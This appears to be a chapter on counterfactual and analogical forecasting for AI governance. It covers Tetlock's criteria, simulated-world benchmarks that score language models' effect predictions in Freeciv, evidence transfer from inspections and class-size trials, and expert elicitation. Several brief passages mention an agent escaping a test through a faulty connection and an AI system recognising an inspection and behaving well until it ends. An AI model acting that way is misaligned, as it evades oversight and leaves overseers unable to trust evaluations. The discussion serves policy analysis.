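Counterfactual reasoning usually means changing one fact, keeping everything else that is compatible with the change, and tracing the consequences forward. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging the result.

| Criterion | What it requires |
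|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and which outcome would differ |
| Logical consistency | The links from the change to the outcome must be compatible with each other and with the change |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few well-established facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | The links must agree with well-established theory |
| Statistical consistency | The links must agree with well-established statistical patterns |
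| Projectability | The links must have implications that researchers can test on other cases |

A counterfactual can satisfy most of these criteria and still leave the size of the effect very uncertain, as a case from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* gives the dates. On 8 February 2020, American public health officials began noticing that the coronavirus test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were malfunctioning. The CDC was confident it could remake the faulty third component, but by 19 February it still couldn't get the component to work. On 26 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised laboratories to use the original kit without it. It is unclear how many people would have died if the FDA had given that advice on 12 February.

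This question does well on clarity and historical consistency because it shifts the date of one real decision by two weeks, and the laboratories already had the kits. Asking how the pandemic would have gone under a different president would mean changing thousands of decisions at once.

Logical consistency is harder to achieve, because the FDA would have needed a reason to act earlier. If officials had been more frightened of the virus, they would probably also have restricted gatherings sooner, and those restrictions would account for some of the lives saved. The licensing example had the same problem. The counterfactual best isolates the effect of acting earlier if it assumes a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a senior official's impatience with the repair.

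The first consequence is fairly secure: laboratories would have started testing about two weeks earlier. How many infections they would have found depends on whom doctors sent for testing, and the number of deaths depends on how much sooner people would have reacted to the results. If infections double every *d* days and people start taking precautions *t* days earlier, the number infected by that point is smaller by a factor of

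2^(t/d)

If the number doubles every three days, reacting 14 days earlier makes it 25 times smaller, while reacting two days earlier makes it only 1.6 times smaller. The formula comes from epidemic theory, and case records give a rough value for *d*. Nobody has a record of *t*, so the trace becomes guesswork at this point. A researcher could check whether countries that had working tests sooner also reacted sooner, but some of them may have had tests early because their governments were already alert.

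Counterfactuals about machines are often easier to check. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a forecasting seminar led by Tetlock (2015), participants discussed the loss of Air France flight 447, whose air-pressure probes froze and gave false readings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that blaming the probes implies a forecast that replacing them on other aircraft will reduce accidents. Tetlock agreed that engineers can test claims like this, but added that the crash had many other causes, including a pilot who had slept for one hour. He also said that experts who can explain a crash still can't predict the next one.

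Some claims about AI incidents resemble the one about the probes. For example, if a faulty internet connection let an agent out of a test, engineers can fix the connection and rerun the test. The claim that licensing would have prevented the July breach is more like the one about the test kits, because it depends on how a company's managers would have behaved under a rule they never faced.

### Filling the gap with prior beliefs

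When people lack evidence, their answers tend to follow what they already believe. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed in that decade if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say it would, and liberals tended to say it wouldn't. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure political views. Both sides readily agreed that Reagan could have died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him, which nobody can check. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

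The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since some people may have become conservatives because they had good reasons to credit Reagan. But in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview by Nathan Labenz, Tetlock adds that neither side had expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms to be so radical. Afterwards, each side explained the Soviet collapse with the theory it already held, which looks much more like rationalisation.

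Imagining alternative outcomes has mixed results. Tetlock describes an experiment in which forecasters who thought about other ways events could have turned out remembered their own earlier predictions more accurately. In other experiments, after people considered ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, the probabilities they gave to the possible endings added up to far more than 100%. A panel that lists ways an AI incident could have been worse may likewise overestimate how likely each one was.

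Researchers can't use real history to correct these errors because it contains only one of the two branches. Tetlock discusses a partial remedy, with the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. If forecasters had predicted events both with and without an invasion, researchers could have scored the predictions for the branch that happened and given more weight to the best forecasters' predictions for the other. Axelrod replied that accuracy on one question carries over to another only if both need the same kind of knowledge. Another workaround is to reward panels of forecasters for predicting each other's answers.

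### Running history twice

A researcher can observe both branches of a simulation by saving the state of the simulated world, changing one thing in a copy, and running both versions forward. Because the researcher imposes the change regardless of the circumstances, the result provides a true answer against which to check the interventional forecast P(Y|do(X)).

One run of each branch is rarely enough, because chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of a disaster from 30% to 20%, and the luck in the two branches is independent. There is a 24% chance that the disaster happens only without the measure, which makes the measure look effective, and a 14% chance that it happens only with the measure, which makes it look harmful. The rest of the time, both branches turn out the same. With *n* runs of each branch, the standard error of the estimated effect is

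√[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n]

or about two percentage points for 1,000 runs. Rare events need many more. To measure a fall from 1% to 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1 points, a researcher needs about 15,000 runs of each branch. That is feasible in a simple simulator, whereas real history would take centuries to distinguish between those two risks.

### The FOCUS programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, used this idea to study how well people reason about counterfactuals. Analysts regularly review past failures and conclude that a different method would have avoided them. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly any research had measured how often such conclusions were right. The programme aimed to develop and test better methods.

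According to Quartz, the first round used four simulations: the strategy game *Civilization V*, a pandemic called PurplePox, a world of spreading species called CritterWorld, and a variant of chess. Four teams competed. One consisted of superforecasters, 30 of whom answered 100 questions over a year. Another was a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts, and research companies ran the other two. One of these companies, Raytheon BBN, recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, to see whether people without a forecasting record could learn to reason well about counterfactuals. It gave them an eight-step procedure that alternated individual work with group discussion.

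In one question, the forecasters read a 57-page report on a game in which the Incas had become the strongest power by turn 500. They then had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. Ezra Karger, an economist on the superforecasting team, began with the 50 games his team had been allowed to simulate. Each had six civilisations, so he had 300 observations of how large a civilisation became before he considered the effect of the river. His teammates suggested that a weaker start might help the Incas, since rivals would attack somebody else. The organisers could score the answers because they had rerun the game many times with the river dried up.

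IARPA now says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, and that hundreds of people made predictions in it. Its summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't show how large the improvement was or which methods produced it. Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the skill carried over to real events. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock calls assuming that it does a "leap of faith". He thought the real validation would come if participants later reasoned better about the actual world.

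### Forked worlds for language models

Karger later helped design a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the *Civilization* series. A language model reads a report of roughly 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then continues the game, and the researchers score the forecasts against the outcome.

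For interventional questions, the researchers copied the saved game and made one of two changes: switching a civilisation's government to a republic, or adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the same events with and without being told of the change. The researchers scored both forecasts against what happened in the changed world:

gain = Brier score of the original forecast − Brier score of the updated forecast

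All nine models had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are modest, since a forecaster who moves from 50% to 55% on an event that then happens gains about 0.05.

A positive gain also doesn't prove that a model predicted the effect of the change correctly. Suppose a civilisation would have grown past 25 cities under either government. A model first forecasts a 50% chance of this, then raises it to 70% on the false assumption that becoming a republic causes growth. Its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16, even though the change of government made no difference to the outcome. To catch this error, researchers have to compare the predicted effect with the difference between the two worlds.

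Lee and colleagues also tested whether models were reacting to the change itself or just to the word "if". They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. When the condition was a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse.

The meaning of that rise depends on which world's outcomes the researchers used to score the forecasts, and they don't say. If they used the unchanged world, a worse score should be expected, because the model was describing a different world. If they used the changed world, learning about the republic made the model's forecasts worse than saying 50% every time, which would score 0.25. That would be the opposite of the result for the other nine models. The model reacted to the content of the condition in both cases, but its reaction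 could have been correct only in the first. Lee and colleagues describe this part of their work as a demonstration, not a full test of interventional forecasting.

Models forecasting the amount of gold in a treasury gave a low value and put the chance of the outcome falling below it at only 10%. At the longest horizons, 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half the outcomes fell below it. This kind of overconfidence matters for anyone worried about disasters, and simulations can expose it quickly because they produce many collapses.

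### Comparing predicted and actual effects

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, make the missing comparison. They also use Freeciv, with 475 worlds and eleven kinds of edit, such as changing a civilisation's treasury, destroying some of its cities or making its leader more aggressive. From each saved game they run four versions, which they call arms:

- The *control* continues the game unchanged.
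- The *recheck* repeats the control, to confirm that the game can reproduce itself.
- The *edit* arm makes the real change.
- The *placebo* arm makes a similar change that should hardly matter. For example, a real edit to a personality trait adds 90 points, and its placebo adds three.

A model predicts quantities such as population or military strength with and without the edit. Its predicted effect is the difference between the two answers, and the true effect is the difference between the edit and control arms. The main score, called capture, is

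capture = 1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the true effects)

Capture is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting no effect. If an edit adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the error is 150 and capture is −0.5, even though the model predicted the right direction.

All eleven models had negative capture in the main setting, where they could see reports on every civilisation. The table shows five of them, along with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that also had tools and a game manual. The last two columns give the average size of the predicted effects, in the researchers' standardised units.

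| Model | Direction correct | Capture | Predicted effect, real edits | Predicted effect, placebos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57% | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57% | −0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 76% | +0.13 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

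Answering "no effect" every time would have earned a better capture score than any unaided model got in this setting. The models predicted almost as much change from the placebos as from the real edits, so their predictions seem to have depended more on the mention of an edit than on what it did.

The results on direction are better than they look. An edit can change the sequence of random numbers the game uses, so two branches may diverge by chance. Li and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the true effects would get the direction right only about 71% of the time. By the same reasoning, the highest realistic capture score is about 0.39. The negative scores are still poor, even allowing for this noise, because "no effect" was always an available answer.

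Scaling down every prediction wouldn't solve the problem either. Among predictions with the right direction, 17% to 35%, depending on the model, were more than twice the true effect, but many others were less than half of it.

These results also bear on the opioid model, whose developers tied the credibility of its counterfactuals to the accuracy of its ordinary forecasts. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities in unedited games, roughly matching the version of Sol with the manual, but it predicted the direction of an edit's effect correctly only 57% of the time. Models with higher general capability tended to have better capture scores, so ordinary accuracy has some relevance, but it is a poor substitute for testing the effects directly.

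### What helped the models

The manual explained the game's rules and how its computer players make decisions, and included patterns from 447 other worlds. With the manual and the tools, Sol's capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13. Sol also predicted much smaller effects and reacted far less to placebos. The comparison doesn't separate the manual's contribution from that of the tools and the extra reasoning.

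Smaller amounts of information helped less reliably. Li and colleagues gave three models a short note on how each kind of edit works. In the main setting, one model improved and two got worse, and all three still scored below zero. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the two that got worse, received notes drawn from three complete games. Its capture rose by 0.24 for real edits and by 0.25 for placebos, so it probably got better at forecasting the game in general without learning what particular edits do.

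In a smaller experiment, writing out the mechanism also seemed to help the strongest model, Sol. It predicted effects best when it wrote a program to simulate the game and ran it 50 times with different random numbers. As with the chain of steps in the audit forecast, writing such a program requires the forecaster to say how one change leads to the next. But the game's rules can fit into a program, which may not be true of how an audit affects the real world.

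### From Freeciv to AI governance

Both teams found that models that did well in their games also tended to forecast real events well. Lee and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.43 between game scores and scores on ForecastBench's data questions across 30 models. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall score and three real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison covers only four to six models. An index of general AI capability predicted results even better in three of the four comparisons where they tested it. The leaderboards score predictions of what will happen, so none of these correlations shows that a model good at predicting the effects of game edits can predict the effects of real policies.

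The biggest difference between the game and the real world is that people wrote the game's rules. In the standard version of Freeciv, several personality traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended, so Li and colleagues changed the code to make the traits matter. They therefore partly chose the true effect of aggression in their worlds. A simulator of AI governance would have the same weakness. If its designers assumed that auditors find 40% of the risk, thousands of runs would measure the consequences of that assumption precisely but provide no evidence that it was right.

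The game's players also follow decision procedures that programmers wrote in advance, so they don't adapt to a new rule as companies do. An edit can make a leader more aggressive, but the leader won't work out a new way around a rule. An AI developer facing its first compulsory audit may hire different staff, stop writing things down or lobby for a weaker standard. The Lucas critique is about this kind of adaptation, and neither benchmark tests whether a forecaster can anticipate it. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in their worlds may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

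Researchers could replace the fixed players with language models acting as developers and regulators. Lee and colleagues suggest social simulations of this kind as an extension. Like a tabletop exercise, such a simulation might reveal new ways to evade a rule, but not how often real companies would use them.

A high score in Freeciv is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge AI laws. A low score is somewhat stronger evidence that it can't, because the game is simpler than politics and its rules don't change. But a model may know more about real regulation than about a modified strategy game, because so much has been written about regulation.

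The tendency to overreact is the finding most likely to carry over, and anyone commissioning a forecast can test for it without waiting for a catastrophe. They could ask one panel how much the Illinois audits would reduce catastrophic risk, and ask a similar panel the same question about an otherwise identical law whose auditors check only the formatting of documents. If the first panel said 15% and the second said 12%, most of the 15% would be a response to hearing about a new law. A large gap between the panels would rule out this mistake, but the 15% estimate could still be wrong for other reasons.

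## Transferring evidence from other technologies and crises

Governments have regulated factories, banks and hospitals for decades, and researchers have measured the effects of some of those rules. Forecasters who apply these results to AI are arguing by analogy. To forecast how much inspections of AI companies would help, for example, they need to know how much harm inspections prevented in an older industry and which features of that industry made them work. People often argue instead from a surface likeness: nuclear plants are dangerous and have inspectors, AI is dangerous too, so AI companies should have inspectors. That may be good advice, but it includes no estimate of how much inspections would help.

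*Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) describes inference by analogy as common in policymaking and analyses two well-known failures. In one, the World Bank relied on the success of a nutrition project in Tamil Nadu when it backed a similar one in Bangladesh. In the other, California copied Tennessee's small school classes.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when an effect measured in one population also holds in another. They start with a trial in Los Angeles, where researchers assign a treatment at random and measure its effect in each age group. The researchers also want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

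P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* is the treatment, *z* is an age group, and do(x) means, as before, that somebody imposed the treatment. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. P(y|do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome among treated people in age group *z* in the Los Angeles trial, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. Σz adds up the products of the two over all age groups, which gives the probability of the outcome if everyone in New York had the treatment. Subtracting the same sum for "no treatment" gives the treatment's effect in New York.

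Researchers can weight the responses from the trial to match the new population. For New York, this only requires counting residents by age, which is much cheaper than running another trial.

### Inspections when much of the work is hidden

In an invented example, inspections in an older industry cut severe failures by 60% where inspectors can examine the activity. Inspections still cut failures by 10% where inspectors can't, perhaps because managers become more careful in general. In this example, inspectors can examine 80% of the activity in the older industry and 25% in AI.

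| | Inspectable share | Calculation | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older industry | 80% | 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 10% | 50% |
| AI | 25% | 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% | 22.5% |

The older industry's 50% figure would be more than twice the true effect for AI, even though inspections work equally well on each kind of activity in both fields.

That last condition is demanding, because inspectors who understand a chemical plant may understand much less of what they see at an AI company. If they prevented only 30% of failures in the inspectable work, the average for AI would be 15%.

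The calculation also weights the two kinds of work by their share of activity, which is right only if both are equally likely to fail without inspections. If hidden work at AI companies were four times as likely to fail as the other kind, it would account for 92% of failures, and inspections would prevent about 14% of the total.

Companies may also respond by hiding more work from inspectors. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the treatment changes *z*, the weights must be the shares after the treatment, P*(z|do(x)). If inspections led AI companies to move work out of sight until only 15% was inspectable, and the moved work failed as often as other hidden work, the reduction would be 17.5%.

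A subtler mistake is to sort cases by something that is only correlated with the real cause. In a variant of the city example, the researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. A New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with the same skills may differ greatly in age, and so may respond differently to the treatment. Company size could mislead a forecaster in the same way. Large firms in an older industry may be the easiest to inspect because they keep the best records, while the largest AI developers may be harder to inspect because they have the most secret projects.

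The older industry must also include every kind of activity found in AI. Otherwise, it can't provide evidence of how the missing activities respond to governance measures. It is hard to find an older equivalent of an AI system that recognises an inspection and behaves well until it ends. Volkswagen's diesel cars come close because their software detected emissions tests, but engineers wrote that software to do so on purpose.

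Pearl and Bareinboim propose writing such assumptions into a *selection diagram*, a diagram of causes and effects with a marker on every quantity that may work differently in the two populations. By leaving a quantity unmarked, the analyst claims that it works the same way in both. If every quantity is marked, nothing can transfer. The diagram makes "AI is different" a more useful objection, because the objector has to say which part is different and the advocate has to say which parts aren't. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers prefer listing threats to a result over stating assumptions, because listing threats makes them look prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism.

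### A measured effect from workplace inspections

Inspections of ordinary workplaces are among the few safety measures that have had a fair test. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The US Department of Labor, in a summary with the same title, reports that the number and cost of injuries fell after inspections, with no evidence of lower employment at the inspected firms.

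The random choice matters because inspectors normally go to the more dangerous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would make those inspections look harmful, as licensing did in the thousand invented worlds. Levine and his colleagues also ran a large randomised trial of that programme.

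Some of the conditions behind the California result probably hold for AI. Managers at AI companies also want to avoid fines and bad publicity, and some of the companies' faults are easy for an inspector to find, such as the misconfigured test environments of 2026. The study is a decent reason to expect inspections to help with faults like these.

The randomized study of safety inspections at 818 workplaces is a much weaker guide to preventing catastrophes than to preventing common injuries. Injuries happen often enough to count across that many workplaces, but a factory can prevent cuts and falls without making an explosion any less likely. There are also too few frontier AI developers to divide into two groups. A regulator could still use the same design on a smaller scale by inspecting a random half of one company's test environments, then counting the faults in both halves a few months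 later. This comparison would understate the benefit if engineers heard what the inspectors had found and fixed similar faults in the other half.

Nuclear power is a closer match for the scale of the harm, but the evidence is worse. After Three Mile Island, the regulator tightened its rules nationwide, so no American plants remained under the old rules for comparison.

### When a measured effect was tried elsewhere

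In the late 1980s, Tennessee ran one of the best-known experiments in public policy. Across 79 schools, researchers randomly assigned young pupils and their teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. Von Hippel and Wagner report in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?* that small classes raised test scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations. A gain of 0.20 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

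The result agreed with earlier research. A summary of longer randomised studies had put the expected gain, in standard deviations, at

0.45 × ln(old class size / new class size)

The predicted gain from cutting classes from 22.5 pupils to 15 is therefore 0.18. A cut from 30 to 20, which California made from 1996, has the same predicted gain because the ratio is the same. California's scores didn't rise. Von Hippel and Wagner report that smaller classes alone would have raised scores by about 0.1, but schools had to hire so many new and underqualified teachers that the benefit disappeared. Experienced teachers also left poor schools for new vacancies in richer areas. Florida spent at least a billion dollars a year on smaller classes without any gain in scores, and inexperienced teachers don't seem to have been the reason there.

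Tennessee couldn't repeat its own success either. It gave its 17 poorest districts money to cut classes to 15 pupils, and von Hippel and Wagner find no evidence that scores improved. The districts apparently didn't hire the extra teachers, so class sizes may never have fallen. A later statewide programme cut the average class from 26 to 25, for which the formula predicts a gain of 0.02, too small to notice. These programmes are weak evidence on whether small classes work, since the state hardly tried them. California's programme is more worrying for a forecaster because the state did shrink its classes, and doing so had a side effect that the experiment had not revealed.

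Good results can also come from unusually favourable places. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined a programme by the company Opower that mails households energy-saving tips and compares their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme had 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households, so its effects should have been easy to predict. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the other 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points on average, a large error for a programme whose savings the press put at around 2%. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers had joined early, and many had begun with the households that used the most energy.

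Medical trials can also overstate how well a treatment will work elsewhere. Allcott describes two trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but other researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. The first AI audits will probably involve willing developers and the best auditors available, so forecasters should expect early results to overstate how well audits would work more widely.

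In the Opower data, randomised trials from other places still gave better predictions than non-randomised studies of the same place, and Allcott does not conclude that people should stop borrowing results. Evidence from elsewhere can be the best available even when it is biased, especially in a field like AI, which has very little evidence of its own.

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, studied how well the effects found in one study predict those found in others in international development. According to Collins, in *Generalisability*, she collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme. Using one study to predict whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect gave the right answer 61% of the time. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*, add that a typical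 result differs from the average of earlier similar studies by almost 100%. With an error of that size, the 22.5% in the inspection example could be anywhere from about zero to 45%.

These transfers were between programmes of the same kind, and going from factories to AI is a bigger step. However, Vivalt found that accounting for each study's features reduces the variation appreciably. For instance, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, which is a reason to lower any estimate from a carefully run pilot before applying it to a state-wide law.

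### What past crises show about institutions

People discussing AI governance usually draw on famous crises rather than trials. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House argue that an AI crisis could make binding international rules possible, and support this with three case studies: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose the cases to cover different kinds of response, and relied on published material and expert interviews.

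In the 2008 financial crisis, every major economy had failing banks at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act, and they understood how the crisis was spreading. New capital rules and a new international board for financial stability followed. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million. It led the UK to reorganise how it handles cyberattacks but produced few international rules, because no international body had the authority to make them. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but led to few lasting international institutions or rules. The World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything, and governments argued over who was to blame.

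Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, capable institutions already exist, and somebody has the authority to act quickly. This theory is about whether governments will adopt measures, not how much those measures would reduce harm. Chatham House notes that the success of the financial response is still disputed, although the scale of the reforms is not. To learn whether the new capital rules made banks safer, a researcher would have to estimate how many banks would have failed without them.

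Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions on adoption. The financial crisis met all four and the pandemic, on Chatham House's account, did not, so any one of them could explain most of the difference. A forecaster would learn more from a crisis with a clear cause and weak institutions, or one with an unclear cause and strong institutions. The study is still useful for forecasting which rules will exist in 2030. Since crises mostly strengthen existing institutions, measures that already have a draft and an agency to run them should get a higher probability of adoption than measures that would have to be invented during an emergency.

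### Structured analogies

Experimental evidence suggests that people forecast better with analogies when they follow a procedure. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave experts short, mostly disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The experts had to say which of three to six possible decisions the parties had reached.

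Some experts gave their judgement. Others listed every similar case they could think of, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which possible decision best matched its outcome. The researchers used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. One expert compared the takeover to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the forecast was the outcome of the bank takeover.

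| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| – from experts with one analogy | 38% |
| – from experts with two or more | 56% |
| – from experts with two or more and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies beat unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two of them, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport. In the other six, the average gain was under five percentage points. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, so the people who could think of analogies might have been better forecasters anyway. But experts who tried the method and couldn't think of any analogies did slightly better than those asked only for their judgement, which is some evidence against this.

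The experts were also worse than the rule at using their own analogies. In 22 cases, their forecasts contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Discussing the conflicts with colleagues didn't improve accuracy.

The method suits questions about what people will decide. For example, a developer that gets a bad audit has a short list of options: fix the fault, dispute the finding or change auditors. An expert on financial or environmental audits could supply several comparable cases, which could help estimate the correction link in the audit chain. The method has no obvious use for estimating how much audits reduce catastrophic risk, because none of the cases experts remember includes a measure of that reduction.

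### Do people just pick the familiar case?

Decision-makers often use analogies. Green and Armstrong cite research finding that a third of the testimony at US Senate hearings on the country's first development aid programme relied on analogies, and that most early decisions in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts drawn from them. A common complaint is that decision-makers choose whichever analogy is most familiar. Green and Armstrong suspect that people without a procedure find one case that supports their forecast and stop looking.

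Their example is an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved based on a comparison with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe, and ten years later a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. The agency had picked Milford Haven because it seemed the most comparable site, so the mistake was relying on a single case with a short record. None of this evidence separates familiarity from other possible reasons for a choice.

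In the experiment, familiarity with a case helped. Forecasts based on cases from the experts' own lives, or the lives of people close to them, were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% for cases they knew only second-hand. Long experience in managing conflicts did not make forecasts more accurate.

The bigger difficulty may be getting people to use the cases they know. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team designing a school course. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the course took eight years. After they made this forecast, Kahneman asked one of them, who had a lot of experience with such courses, to think of similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years, although his own forecast a moment earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's.

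### Borrowing the mechanism instead of the number

Analogies are more reliable for identifying how a measure could work or fail than for estimating the size of its effect. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, but applying a percentage from one field to another requires measured effects and many matching conditions.

California's schools show how a rule that suddenly requires many more members of a skilled profession can lower the quality of the people doing the work. Compulsory audits would have the same effect if few people know how to examine a frontier model, and the four-link audit chain doesn't account for this. If newly hired auditors found half as much of the risk, detection would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the estimated benefit of the audits from 15% to under 8%. Those numbers don't come from California, whose experience only suggests checking for a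 shortage of auditors. A forecaster can do that by comparing the number of qualified auditors with the work the law creates.

The WannaCry attackers used a known software flaw, which suggests that people don't always apply a remedy even when one exists. Some hospital organisations also shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. If a government ordered a company to switch off a widely used AI model, hospitals and banks that depended on it could face similar disruption, and an estimate of the order's benefits should subtract that harm.

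An opponent of any measure can find many ways that similar measures have failed, so a list of failures proves little without some idea of how likely each one is in AI. It helps to ask why the same failure didn't occur where the measure worked. Tennessee's class-size experiment covered only 79 schools, which was probably too few to cause a shortage of teachers. A pilot audit of one or two AI developers could go well for the same reason, without showing whether there would be enough auditors if every developer needed one in the same year.

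## Asking experts how much a safeguard would reduce risk

The audit forecast needed an estimate of the share of risk that auditors would find, and neither the incident record nor the analogies supplied one. In practice, such estimates come from people who know the field. *Expert elicitation* is a formal procedure for collecting their probability judgements and combining them into one estimate.

Expert elicitation suits some questions better than others. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject, because researchers could measure it in principle but not in practice. They also relay a warning that nobody may have expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. In the audit chain, whether an auditor can find a flaw resembles the toxicity question, but whether managers then fix it depends on behaviour,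 so a panel's estimates probably deserve more trust on detection than on correction.

### Three ways to question a panel

In the *Delphi* method, experts answer separately and anonymously and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers, and this repeats for several rounds. A review, *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), names reduced social pressure as a major strength, since a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without knowing whose answer it is. The answers usually move closer together. This may be because the experts learned from each other's reasons, or because they moved toward the middle of the answers in the summary.

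Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out a modified Delphi with a proper conversation in the middle. The name stands for its four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert researches the question alone and answers in private. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider the evidence for them before they settle on a favourite number.
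2. *Discuss.* The group sees all the answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misreadings of the question, and nobody has to agree.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert answers again in private.
4. *Aggregate.* An analyst averages the second answers.

For a quantity, experts also say how confident they are that the truth lies between their two extremes. The analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to the same confidence level. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* the lower and upper values, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the common level, then

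new lower value = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper value = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is that auditors would find 40% of the risk, and the expert is 60% confident that the true figure is between 20% and 60%. Converting all the experts' ranges to a common confidence level of 80% would widen this one to between 13% and 67%.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the benefit of discussion with a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one put it at 0.50 or lower, and the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion removed most of the error, but taking the median of the first-round estimates would have done so too.

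Neither method shows which experts are reliable, but Cooke's *classical model* does, by mixing test questions with the questions the analysts want answered. The test questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The range between the lowest and highest values should contain the true value 90% of the time.

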